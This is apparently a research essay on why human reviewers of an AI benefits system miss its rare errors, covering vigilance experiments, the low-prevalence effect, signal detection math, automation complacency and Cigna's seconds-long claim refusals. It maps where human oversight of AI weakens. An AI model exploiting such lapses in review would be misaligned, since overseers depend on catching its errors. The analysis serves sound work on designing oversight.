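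The most informative approach is to change one condition and see whether the catch rate changes. For example, the office could halve a clerk's caseload for two weeks. A rise in the share of errors caught would suggest that time pressure had been the problem, and a fall would suggest underload. But at an error rate of 0.5%, the clerk would see only about five errors in that time, and a change from one catch to two could easily be chance. Pooling results across clerks would help little, because the whole office needs only two or three full-time clerks. The office would have to run the trial for many months or insert errors deliberately.

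### When a remedy makes another problem worse

An office that misjudges the cause can do harm. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, an essay on the psychology of overseeing AI, Hallsworth (2026) contrasts "verification burdens", which come from too much mental stimulus, with "vigilance atrophy", which comes from too little. Both can affect the same person on the same day, and they call for almost opposite responses.

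Hallsworth describes a verification burden as the effort of evaluating an output that reviewers did not create and whose reasoning they can't inspect. Generative AI adds to this burden because its explanations can be as fluent for wrong answers as for right ones. If the benefits AI attached a page of plausible reasoning to every decision, clerks would have more to read, and a misread payslip might be no easier to spot. As evidence, Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers that linked a high degree of AI oversight to 12% more mental fatigue, though this link does not establish that oversight caused the fatigue.

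These two categories do not correspond exactly to overload and underload. A difficult check can be tiring even without a deadline, though it adds time pressure if the caseload stays the same. Vigilance atrophy covers complacency, fading skills and a weaker sense of responsibility as well as low stimulation. Hallsworth also suggests that professionals who resent being sidelined might overrule an AI out of boredom or ill will. If so, underload could lead reviewers to override correct decisions as well as approve cases they haven't read, and a high override rate would not prove that reviews were careful.

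Hallsworth suggests countering vigilance atrophy by, among other things, having people practise the tasks AI has taken over. Suppose each clerk in the benefits office decided 10 files a day from scratch, at 20 minutes each. That would leave less than a minute and a half for each of the other 190 files. If a check takes one minute, the clerk could fit in the practice and might welcome the variety, but if it takes six, the practice would make an already impossible workload worse.

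Cutting the caseload carries the opposite risk. If a check takes one minute, halving the load from 200 files a day to 100 increases the clerk's spare time from 4.7 hours to 6.3. A manager who mistook underload for time pressure would then have left the clerk with even less to do. Hallsworth's suggestions for easing verification burdens include limiting how many AI systems one person supervises and giving reviewers time away from oversight. These could help an overworked reviewer but would do little for a clerk who already spends half the day waiting.

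Adding an unrelated task to relieve boredom can harm performance. Chan and Atchley, in *Effects of Cell Phone Conversations on Driver Performance*, tested the popular belief that a phone call helps drivers stay alert on a monotonous road. People performed worse in the simulator when they talked while driving. By contrast, the extra demand in Dunn and Williamson's experiment was part of driving the train. An office that wants to keep its clerks engaged would probably do better to give them harder files than to have them answer the phone between easy ones.

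### Reviews that take seconds

The best-documented case of reviewers deciding in seconds comes from American health insurance. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records showing that doctors at the insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it, and flagged mismatches. Former employees said that doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

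At that average, doctors spent about 100 hours on the 300,000 refusals. At the benefits office's 2.4 minutes per case, they would have spent 12,000 hours. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the two months. Working normal hours and doing nothing else, that doctor would have had less than 10 seconds for each claim.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, himself a physician, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An independent reviewer who read the medical record then found the test necessary, seven months after the patient had taken it. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

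Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. According to The Hospitalist, members of Cigna's health plans sued the company in California, alleging that it failed to conduct the thorough, fair and objective reviews that state rules require.

If the records and the former employees' accounts are accurate, the doctors were not underloaded, because they had an enormous number of claims to handle. The work was monotonous, but that does not explain why they left the files unopened from the start. Time pressure is a better explanation, since reviewing every claim properly would have required far more doctors. But a few more seconds per claim would have changed nothing as long as the procedure let them sign without looking at the evidence.

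The main cause seems to have been how the company designed the work. The former executive who led the system's development told ProPublica that individual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors. Reviewing a low-cost claim could cost more than paying it, so a quick refusal saved the cost of both the review and the claim. The company also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases. The case is strong evidence that review can be nominal, but it gives the underload objection little support because ProPublica's report does not establish how often the algorithm was right.

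A review that takes seconds can still be good. The airport screeners in the four-month study averaged 3.6 to 3.8 seconds per image and found about 86% of the fictional threats. The evidence they needed was in the single image in front of them.

Breast screening provides a closer comparison with the benefits office, because cancers are about as rare as the AI's errors. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed how 360 specialists in England read the mammograms of more than a million women. Screening detected cancer in 0.82% of the women, and the specialists spent a median of 36 seconds on each woman. Their detection of cancers did not decline over 200 consecutive cases. Over those cases, the average time per case fell from about 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell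 from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. After a break, the recall rate rose partway back.

A manager who saw only the time stamps and the recall rate might have concluded that the specialists were losing concentration. But these specialists chose their own pace and breaks, and they interpreted the images themselves instead of checking an AI's answer. Results may also differ between programmes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which cancer detection fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, although that study did not count cancers the screening missed.

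Some reviewers miss errors even when they are alert and have varied work and plenty of time. Someone who rarely finds an error may stop searching too soon because they no longer expect one, and someone who gains nothing from a careful check may choose to skip it. Changing the caseload or rotating staff would not necessarily remove either cause.

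## Why alert reviewers miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes the 2005 experiment that made the effect widely known, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The AI in the benefits office makes errors even more rarely, in one case in 200.

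In a typical vigilance experiment, the signal appears only briefly, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss it. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, points out that a screening image stays on the display until the person moves on. A benefits file also stays in view, so a clerk who misses an error in it could have looked again.

Kunar, following a model by Wolfe and Van Wert, gives two reasons why people miss rare targets. People stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and they want stronger evidence before they report one. A clerk who has seen no error since Monday might close a file before reaching the third payslip, or might notice an odd figure and decide it is probably fine. Eye-tracking studies support the first reason. When targets are rare, people make fewer eye movements and more often never look at the target.

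Some researchers have suggested a simpler cause: people get so used to pressing the "nothing there" key that they press it by reflex, even when they have seen the target. If so, letting people correct their last answer would solve the problem. One early study found that it did, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that later researchers could not replicate this result.

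### Radiologists and airport screeners

The best evidence from professionals comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case as a test. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a single session, in which half the women had cancer.

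The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), though that difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew that the session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that this would have reduced the measured effect of prevalence. They add that the ideal experiment is impossible, because no clinic could raise its cancer rate to 50% without the staff noticing. Wolfe says that ordinary screening misses 20–30% of cancers and suggests that low prevalence may account for perhaps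 half of those misses.

Other studies have found similar effects in specialists who read cervical smears and in newly trained airport screeners. However, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) also cites two field studies that do not fit the pattern.

The largest body of data on targets rarer than 1% comes from a game in which players look for illegal items. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from the game in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

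Those percentages are for each kind of item, not for illegal items as a whole. This matters in an office because errors there also come in different kinds. If the AI makes 50 mistakes a month and only one involves a foreign pension, a clerk who has learned to look for misread payslips has to spot an error that appears once in 10,000 files.

### How much evidence justifies an objection

A person's miss rate depends on both how well they can tell targets from everything else and how readily they report one. Signal detection theory measures these separately. Suppose that each file gives the clerk an impression, of strength x, of how wrong the AI's decision looks. The values of x for correct decisions form a bell curve, and those for wrong decisions form another curve further to the right. The sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations.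 The clerk objects whenever x exceeds a cut-off. The criterion, c, is the position of that cut-off relative to the point midway between the curves. A positive c means that the clerk leans towards approving.

The best place for the cut-off depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the share of decisions that are wrong. Before opening the file, the odds that the AI has erred are p/(1−p). An impression of strength x multiplies those odds by e raised to the power d'x. Objecting is worthwhile once the odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Solving for the cut-off gives

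c = ln[((1−p)/p) × (cost of false alarm / cost of miss)] / d'

The clerk then catches the share of errors whose impressions lie above c, which is Φ(d'/2 − c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share of correct decisions flagged by mistake is Φ(−d'/2 − c). With d' = 2, the formula gives these results:

| Decisions that are wrong | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion c | Catch rate | Correct decisions flagged |
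|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 2.65 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 0.69 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.50 | 31% | 0.6% |

The clerk's eyesight, training and effort are the same in every row. In the second row, there are 199 correct decisions for each wrong one, so a wrong decision must be 199 times as likely as a correct one to give the clerk a particular impression before that impression makes an error as likely as not. Hardly any impressions are that strong, so the clerk catches only two or three of the month's 50 errors. The clerk also flags about one correct decision, which leaves the office with roughly 49 mistakes instead of 50, the fewest possible with any cut-off for flagging decisions.

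If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the clerk should catch 31 of the 50 errors but also flag about 450 correct decisions (a later section weighs this trade-off). That ratio is plausible if an objection only sends the file to a colleague for a second look, but much less so if it overturns the decision outright, since a wrong refusal by a clerk hurts an applicant as much as one by the AI.

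In the last row, the supplier has cut the error rate to one in 1,000. The costs and the clerk are unchanged, but the catch rate halves, and review corrects three errors a month instead of 31.

A d' of 2 is reasonable for a hard judgement by an expert. The radiologists' hits and false alarms correspond to a d' of about 1.8 in the session where half the women had cancer. Their results in the clinic imply a criterion of only about 0.2, whereas the formula would put it above 2.5 at a prevalence of 1% if both errors were equally bad. They behaved as though missing a cancer were far worse than recalling a healthy woman, as most patients would want, but they still missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic.

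Raising the stakes seems to help less than the formula implies. Hadjipanayi and colleagues gave people larger rewards for finding the rarer of several targets. This reduced the low-prevalence effect but didn't remove it, and with the rewards they used, prevalence affected performance more than reward did. Earlier studies of reward have had mixed results, and in one, a large enough reward restored the detection of rare targets. So a manager who tells clerks that a missed error counts 50 times as much as a needless query can't assume they will act accordingly.

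### What happens to the criterion in experiments

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 effects from 29 publications, using experiments that compared rare targets (1–30% of trials) with targets on about half of trials. It expressed each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. The average for the criterion was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The negative value means that people demanded more evidence when targets were rare, and the shift is very large by the usual conventions. The average for sensitivity was 0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero.

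In the benefits office example, reviewers faced with rare errors can still tell a wrong decision from a right one about as well as before, but they need more convincing before they object. This fits the radiologists who found, in a test session, the cancers that had been missed in the clinic. Training clerks to recognise errors could therefore leave much of the problem in place. However, the statistics do not perfectly separate the ability to recognise errors from the willingness to object. A reviewer who stops reading early says "fine" more often, and part of that can appear in the statistics as a stricter criterion for objecting.

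The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a pattern that can arise when weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are the likelier explanation, because the experiments varied a great deal. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying effects because they lacked data. The true average may well be smaller than 1.80, but it would take a great many unpublished studies that found no shift to bring it to zero. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

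### Reviewers who never learn what they missed

Feedback after every trial increased the shift by about 0.97 standard deviations compared with no feedback. When targets are rare, people are told after almost every trial that there was nothing to find, so they learn to expect nothing. Feedback summaries at the end of a block of trials had no reliable effect, though all six estimates came from one publication.

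This affects how far the laboratory results apply to offices, because a clerk who approves a wrong decision usually hears nothing about it. Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect in many workplaces. But a sizeable shift evidently remains without feedback, since the average across all the studies was 1.80. The radiologists at the urban hospital also got little feedback on their misses.

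In some tasks the effect depends entirely on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which people matched unfamiliar faces, spotted road hazards or identified cancerous blood cells. Participants became less willing to report rare targets only when they were told after each answer whether it was right. Without feedback, people sorting items along a continuous scale can even shift the other way. As one category becomes rarer, they widen it to include items they would earlier have left out. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change.

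Part of a benefits clerk's work resembles that kind of sorting, because whether an applicant has made "reasonable efforts" to find a job is a matter of degree. As the AI improves and clear mistakes disappear, a clerk with no feedback might start objecting to judgements that would have seemed acceptable a year earlier. Wrongful overrides would then increase, even if the catch rate didn't fall. The clerk's idea of a mistake has less room to expand with a misread payslip, because the figure either matches or doesn't.

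An office that gives its clerks supportive feedback must therefore choose it carefully. An evening message that 199 of the day's 200 approvals were correct would be accurate and encouraging, but it might well make the clerks less likely to catch the next error.

### When the AI has already given its answer

In most of these experiments, people searched unaided, whereas a reviewer starts from a decision the AI has already made. Several studies have added a machine's advice to the search for rare targets.

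*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) examines the situation closest to the reviewer's. In four experiments, 152 students each examined 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a simulated cancer. An aid gave its verdict in words beside the image. In two experiments it commented only when it suspected cancer, and in the other two it labelled every image, for example "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent". Overall, participants missed more cancers on images the aid had not flagged, and they applied a stricter criterion for reporting cancer on those images. The difference was larger when every image carried a label. One experiment showed the opposite pattern for misses, which the researchers could not explain, and none included a group without an aid.

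The aid was much less accurate than the benefits AI. It missed a third of the cancers and wrongly flagged a third of the healthy images. But of the 190 images it did not flag, only 10 (about 5%) showed cancer, and the unflagged images are the ones that resemble a clerk's queue. An office whose software labels every file "eligible" or "not eligible" uses the format that produced the greater reliance.

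The rarity of errors and reliance on an aid seem to compound each other. In *Worse in real life*, Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) used an artificial task modelled on breast screening, in which an aid marked suspicious places. Earlier work had suggested that people are more likely to overlook a target the aid has failed to mark, and they found that this effect was larger when targets were rare. Kunar likewise found that correct marks reduced misses, but misses stayed high when the mark was wrong or absent.

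Telling reviewers how accurate the system is, as the AI Act's emphasis on understanding a system's limits seems to encourage, may not help them catch rare errors. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, tested this on 645 people, with cancers in 6% of images. The aid correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, and the researchers told half of its users the figure. Knowing it did not change how many cancers they missed, but it led to more false alarms with the two less accurate aids and lowered sensitivity overall. After correction for the number of comparisons, no version of the aid significantly reduced misses compared with having no aid.

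The wording of a warning may matter more than the accuracy figure it gives. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that people who knew beforehand about the harm an aid could do relied on it less and kept its benefits. A warning to clerks might describe the AI's mistakes and what happened to the applicants, instead of quoting an accuracy of 99.5%, which mainly leads clerks to expect no errors.

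### From images to files

Most of the conditions that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets on 2–5% of trials, and few went below 1%. Estimates of how much worse detection gets between 5% and 0.5% therefore depend on which curve one extends. Their analysis found a roughly linear relationship, with each percentage point of prevalence moving the criterion by about 0.05 standard deviations, so the drop from 5% to 0.5% would add almost nothing. The signal detection formula uses the odds of a target instead, and there the same drop moves the best criterion nearly as far as the drop from 50% to 5% does.

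Wolfe's original results look more like the formula. Misses rose by nine percentage points as prevalence fell from 50% to 10%, and by another 14 as it fell from 10% to 1%. The game data on very rare items also suggest that detection keeps getting worse. But people shift less than would be optimal under the formula if both kinds of mistake were equally bad. If the participants had no bias at 50% prevalence, their 7% miss rate there implies a d' of about 3. With that d', the optimal strategy at 1% prevalence would miss 53% of the tools, but the participants missed only 30%. The 5% catch rate in the table is the calculated optimum under harsh assumptions, and it would be a poor forecast of what clerks do.

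Reading a file also differs from searching an image. Many of the AI's errors are obvious once the clerk compares its figure with the payslip, so d' could be well above 2. At d' = 4 and an error rate of 0.5%, the formula gives a catch rate of 75% even if a miss is only as bad as a false alarm, and 95% if a miss is 50 times as bad. A stricter criterion reduces the catch rate only a little when the evidence is overwhelming. The danger with clear factual errors is that the clerk stops before reaching the payslip, which can happen at more points in a 30-page file than in a single image. The evidence is weaker for matters of judgement, so the criterion matters more there.

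No study described here measured clerks reviewing an AI's written decisions at an error rate below 1%. The effect may still apply to them, because it has appeared with letters, luggage, smears and mammograms, among both students and specialists. The main reason for doubt is that it disappeared in some tasks when people got no feedback, and some of those tasks, such as face matching, are fairly similar to checking a document. It would be reasonable to expect clerks to miss a larger share of errors as the error rate falls, but not to estimate how much larger.

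### Rarity without idleness

Reviewers can miss rare errors even when they have enough to do. The clerk in the signal detection model never tires and gives every file full attention, but still lets most errors through when errors are rare and a missed error is as bad as a false alarm. Evans and colleagues illustrate this habit of doubting rare events with "Was that a flying saucer? Probably not," and say it is probably adaptive in most of life.

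Alertness plays some part in finding rare targets. Peltier and Becker measured several abilities and traits in 141 students and tested them on a search in which 10% of displays contained a target. Five measures significantly predicted success: a 15-minute vigilance test, visual working memory, control of attention, introversion, and performance on the same search with common targets. Performance on the common-target search had a correlation of 0.67 with success, and the vigilance test had a correlation of 0.29, which suggests that staying alert helped less than being good at the search.

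The low-prevalence effect therefore depends only on the first half of the objection's second premise, that there are few errors to find, so "rarity objection" would be a more accurate name. The objection is also harder to answer, because an office can't avoid the effect by keeping its clerks busy. Doubling a clerk's caseload doubles the number of errors in the queue but leaves the error rate at one in 200. Better job design might remove boredom, which is a side effect of the system, but the office buys the system because its errors are rare.

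This explanation also weakens the objection somewhat. The radiologists found 70% of the cancers at a prevalence of about 1%, so their review was far from nominal. If reviewers can still recognise errors and have only changed how much evidence they require, then changing the consequences of mistakes or how often reviewers expect errors can reverse the shift. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn, and many attempted remedies have failed or have increased false alarms along with detections. Those that have shown some promise include inserting known targets and giving feedback that exaggerates misses, and both work by making errors seem more common than they are. A clerk who has stopped expecting errors therefore needs to see them more often, or at least to believe they are more common, rather than to get the harder files that would help an underloaded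 clerk.

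## Monitoring automation that almost never fails

The objection's third premise, that people stop checking effectively, concerns both the rarity of errors and the effect of spending hours or months alongside a system that works. Psychologists have mostly studied this effect by asking people to watch a machine and respond when something goes wrong. These experiments match the premise more closely than studies of luggage or mammogram searches do, although most of the machines were far less reliable than the benefits office's AI.

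### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more submarines the longer they had been on watch, and the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth devised. A six-inch pointer moved one step every second around a plain white surface. Occasionally it skipped a step, and participants had to report the skip. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

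Shalev reports 12 skips in 20 minutes, or 1% of steps, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 per half-hour, or 0.7%. By either figure, skips were almost as rare as errors in the benefits office. But the steps came so quickly that a two-hour watch contained at least 48 skips. A clerk who sees one error a day would need more than two months to see that many.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Across many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

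In one version of Mackworth's experiment, a break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. In another, participants also had to wait for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the message made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply once it came, so they had evidently not lost the ability to see the skips. These results suggest that Shalev is too absolute in concluding that maintaining performance over long periods is "beyond human capacity".

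Mackworth gave some participants a second display, which showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone after an hour, and told them to be on high alert and expect more signals at that point. The warning did not improve their performance, which is discouraging for a law that relies on reviewers' awareness of their own weaknesses.

The clock test cannot separate the effect of rare signals from the tiredness that any long task brings. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021) separated the two by changing only how often people had to act. Participants watched dots move towards an object in the centre of a screen and pressed a button if a dot failed to turn away in time. Half the relevant dots failed to turn in one condition, compared with only 6% in the other. Each condition lasted about half an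 hour.

With practice, participants' miss rate fell from 29% to about 17% when failures were common, but rose from 40% to 76% when failures were rare. The 76% figure is imprecise because each person had only two targets in each block of just under two minutes. Still, the trends ran in opposite directions on the same display, so time on the task was not enough to cause the decline.

### A machine that fails at a steady rate

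Unlike Mackworth's participants, those in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) had a machine to rely on. The paper reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In its two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored the aircraft's gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions the software missed.

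*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on this design, describes an experiment with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. For some participants, the software always corrected 14 and left two (87.5% reliability). For others, it always corrected nine and left seven (56.25%). For a third group, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. A malfunction that nobody caught disappeared after ten seconds.

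People whose software switched levels were soon detecting more than 80% of the failures it missed, while detection stayed low among those whose software was constant. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, put detection at over 70% when people monitored the gauges without automation. The people with variable software detected more failures while still tracking the target and managing the fuel as well as the others did. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned the automation off. The people used to constant software improved but still did not catch up.

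To explain this, Parasuraman and colleagues drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and keep that view if the device always behaves the same way. Several studies cited in *Vigilance and Target Detection* fit this explanation. In them, people who trained with frequent signals later did better than people who trained with rare ones, whichever rate they faced in the test. A clerk who learned the job when the AI made many mistakes may therefore check its successor more carefully than a new colleague does.

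However, the experiment only partly supports the third premise. Among people whose software performed at a constant level, those whose software missed one malfunction in eight did not do reliably worse than those whose software missed nearly half. According to the underload objection, checking decays as a system improves, but in this experiment it depended on whether the system's performance changed. With only 24 people divided among the conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of reliability, and both levels were far below the benefits AI's 99.5%. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also limit performance at reliabilities of 99% to 100%, but they did not test this.

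Complacency also appeared only when people were busy. Participants who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. If underload were the cause, the people with the least to do should have performed worst. The instructions in the 1992 report may also have encouraged complacency, since the researchers told participants to focus on the tracking and the fuel as well as to supervise the automation. A manager gives a clerk much the same instruction by saying that the AI handles eligibility and that the letters must go out by five.

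The result does not rule out underload in a quieter job. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, or one about every 40 seconds, although the software usually dealt with them. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) studied automation that failed only once in a session, which is closer to a system that almost never fails. Among people who also had the other flight tasks, fewer noticed the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early.

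### Drivers with nothing to do

A partially automated car puts its driver much closer to real underload. The car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must watch the road and take over if the car makes a mistake. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) cites an analysis of one such car whose drivers had to act only every 150 to 250 miles.

Their article reviews 20 papers and leaves out studies in which drivers had or could choose another task, so it concerns people whose only job is to watch, the group that did well in the flight simulation. Despite the title, only two of the papers report studies on real roads. In one, 22 people on a highway pressed a button whenever they felt a vibration. They responded more slowly when the car was driving than when they drove themselves, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive. In the other, ten drivers spent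 less time looking at the road ahead under automation.

The other studies used simulators, where researchers can stage an emergency without hurting anyone. In one study, a parked van pulled out, and drivers relying on the automation reacted more slowly than those driving manually. In another, drivers reacted faster when the car automated only steering or only speed than when it automated both.

Several results were null. One study found no significant difference between manual and automated driving, but it gave each of its 30 drivers only two emergencies, which may have been too weak a test. In two others, drivers did not become significantly slower at spotting a certain billboard or red cars over the drive, though both studies found signs of declining vigilance on other measures. McWilliams and Ward suggest that a detection task may itself keep drivers alert. That is plausible, but it makes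 the underload account hard to refute, because a failure to find the decline can then be attributed to the task used to measure it.

The largest of the road studies also found no difference in arousal or mental demand between manual and partially automated driving. In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving*, Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021) had 71 people drive four partially automated cars, more than twice as many drivers as in the two earlier road studies combined. They measured heart rate, its variation from beat to beat, and responses to a detection task.

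The best evidence that underload has an effect separate from fatigue comes from short drives. Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, noted that drivers had shown problems after only a few minutes of automation, which seems too soon for mental fatigue. They had 20 people drive a simulator for five minutes at a time while listening for certain tones. According to McWilliams and Ward, the drivers' brains responded less strongly to the tones under automation, which suggests they were paying less attention.

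Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew the approach to an airport. When there was more automation and they didn't have to interact with it, the pilots tended to think about unrelated things instead of planning the rest of the flight.

The driving studies and the flight simulation may be compatible. People whose only job is to watch could do it well when something happens every minute, but drift when nothing happens for an hour. But most of the driving studies measured how quickly people responded, and the flight simulation measured whether they noticed a failure at all. The clearest harm from underload in these studies is slower responses, which can make a driver crash but hardly matter in an office, where a clerk loses nothing by taking half a second longer to notice a misread payslip.

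### Runs of correct decisions

In the benefits office, the AI makes one error every 200 files on average. About one time in 20, more than 600 files pass between errors, which is three days' work for one clerk. But a clerk's trust depends on the errors they notice. A clerk who catches 20% of errors notices one in every 1,000 files, so an AI that is right 99.5% of the time seems to be right 99.9% of the time. After the supplier's improvement, the clerk would notice an error only once in 5,000 files, or every 25 working days. Missed errors make the AI look more reliable than it is, which gives the clerk more reason to check less.

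This feedback loop is plausible, but few experiments have varied the length of error-free runs and then measured whether people catch the next error. In May 2026, researchers published a design for one, in which 200 people would check an AI's work on a simulated phishing-detection task after streaks of correct answers. The publication included no results, so it is not yet evidence for the premise.

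A system can also get worse without anyone announcing it. Tan et al. point out that operators then have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while they work. Suppose new application forms doubled the AI's error rate to 1%. At the same catch rate, the clerk would notice an average of two errors a week instead of one. But even at the old error rate, the clerk would notice two or more in about a quarter of weeks by chance, and so would have little reason to be alarmed.

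This also limits how much an office can expect to gain from variable reliability. In the flight simulation, the number of failures left to participants jumped between two and seven every ten minutes, a change they could hardly overlook. An AI whose error rate drifts between 0.3% and 0.7% would look constant to the clerk.

### From gauges to files

The tasks in these experiments differ from case review in their pace, how long an error stays visible, and what the person has to do.

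| Task | Pace | What the person must catch | How long it stays visible | When the person must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock test | One step a second | 0.7–1% of steps | About a second | Only to a skip |
| Flight simulation | 16 malfunctions in ten minutes | 12.5% or 44% of malfunctions | Ten seconds | Only when the software misses one |
| Moving dots (rare condition) | 32 relevant dots in 110 seconds | 6% of relevant dots | Until the dot hits the centre | Only when a dot fails to turn |
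| Automated driving | Continuous | A rare hazard or failure | Often seconds | Only when the car needs help |
| Benefits office | One file every 2.4 minutes on average | 0.5% of files | As long as the file is open | On every file |

The steep decline in the first half-hour is the finding least likely to carry over to reviewing files. *Vigilance and Target Detection* treats the rate of events as probably the most important feature of the display. When events come quickly, people detect fewer signals and their performance usually falls further over time. They also do better when events arrive at regular intervals, because they can rest in between. Mackworth's pointer moved 60 times a minute, whereas a clerk opens a new file less than once every two minutes and can rest before opening it. The breast-screening specialists in England, who also set their own pace, showed no fall in cancer detection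 over 200 cases.

Having to act on every item, rather than only watch, evidently does not solve the problem of rare errors. In Grier and colleagues' factory task, students pressed a key for every good part but still detected fewer faulty ones as time went on. Gouraud and colleagues report that, in another task, where people must hold back when a rare target appears, they detected a larger share of targets when targets were more common. However, the items in these tasks usually come in a rapid stream, so some of the failures may reflect the difficulty of stopping a finger in time, whereas a clerk who has to act on every file has minutes to change course.

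Complacency should carry over better, because it concerns where people choose to look. Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies in which operators looked less often at the raw information when automation interpreted it for them. Having a payslip available all afternoon does not help if the clerk never opens it.

How complacent the clerk becomes may depend on what else the job involves. A clerk who reviews decisions between phone calls and visitors is like the people who had to fly the simulated aircraft while watching its gauges. A clerk who only reviews is more like the people who only watched the gauges, and who caught failures very efficiently. Their software failed at least 25 times as often as the benefits AI does, so an office should not expect its reviewers to do as well. But it would have more reason to relieve reviewers of phone calls than to add tasks to keep them busy.

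## Why careful checking stops paying as AI improves

An alert reviewer who knows how to find errors can still decide that looking for them is not worth the effort. Checking a file takes effort whether or not the AI has made a mistake, but it improves the outcome only if the AI has. As mistakes become rarer, the expected benefit of checking shrinks while the effort stays the same. A reviewer who weighs the two will eventually approve files without reading them, even without being bored, tired or too trusting.

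### The reviewer's calculation

Yin, Su and Li (2026) model this in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. The AI gets a case wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a personal cost c(e), and corrects any error with probability q(e). The final decision is therefore right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). The employer can see whether decisions were right but not how hard the reviewer tried.

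In the simplest case, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, and the employer pays a reward R for each correct decision. The reviewer's expected pay, minus the cost of effort, is

R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

Let R be the reviewer's reward for catching an error, p the AI's error rate, and e the reviewer's effort. A little more effort raises the expected reward at the rate Rp and the burden of checking at the rate e, so the reviewer does best by choosing e = Rp, up to the maximum of 1. A reviewer who makes half the maximum effort catches half the errors. Inducing that effort takes a reward of 5 if the AI errs in 10% of cases and 100 if it errs in 0.5%.

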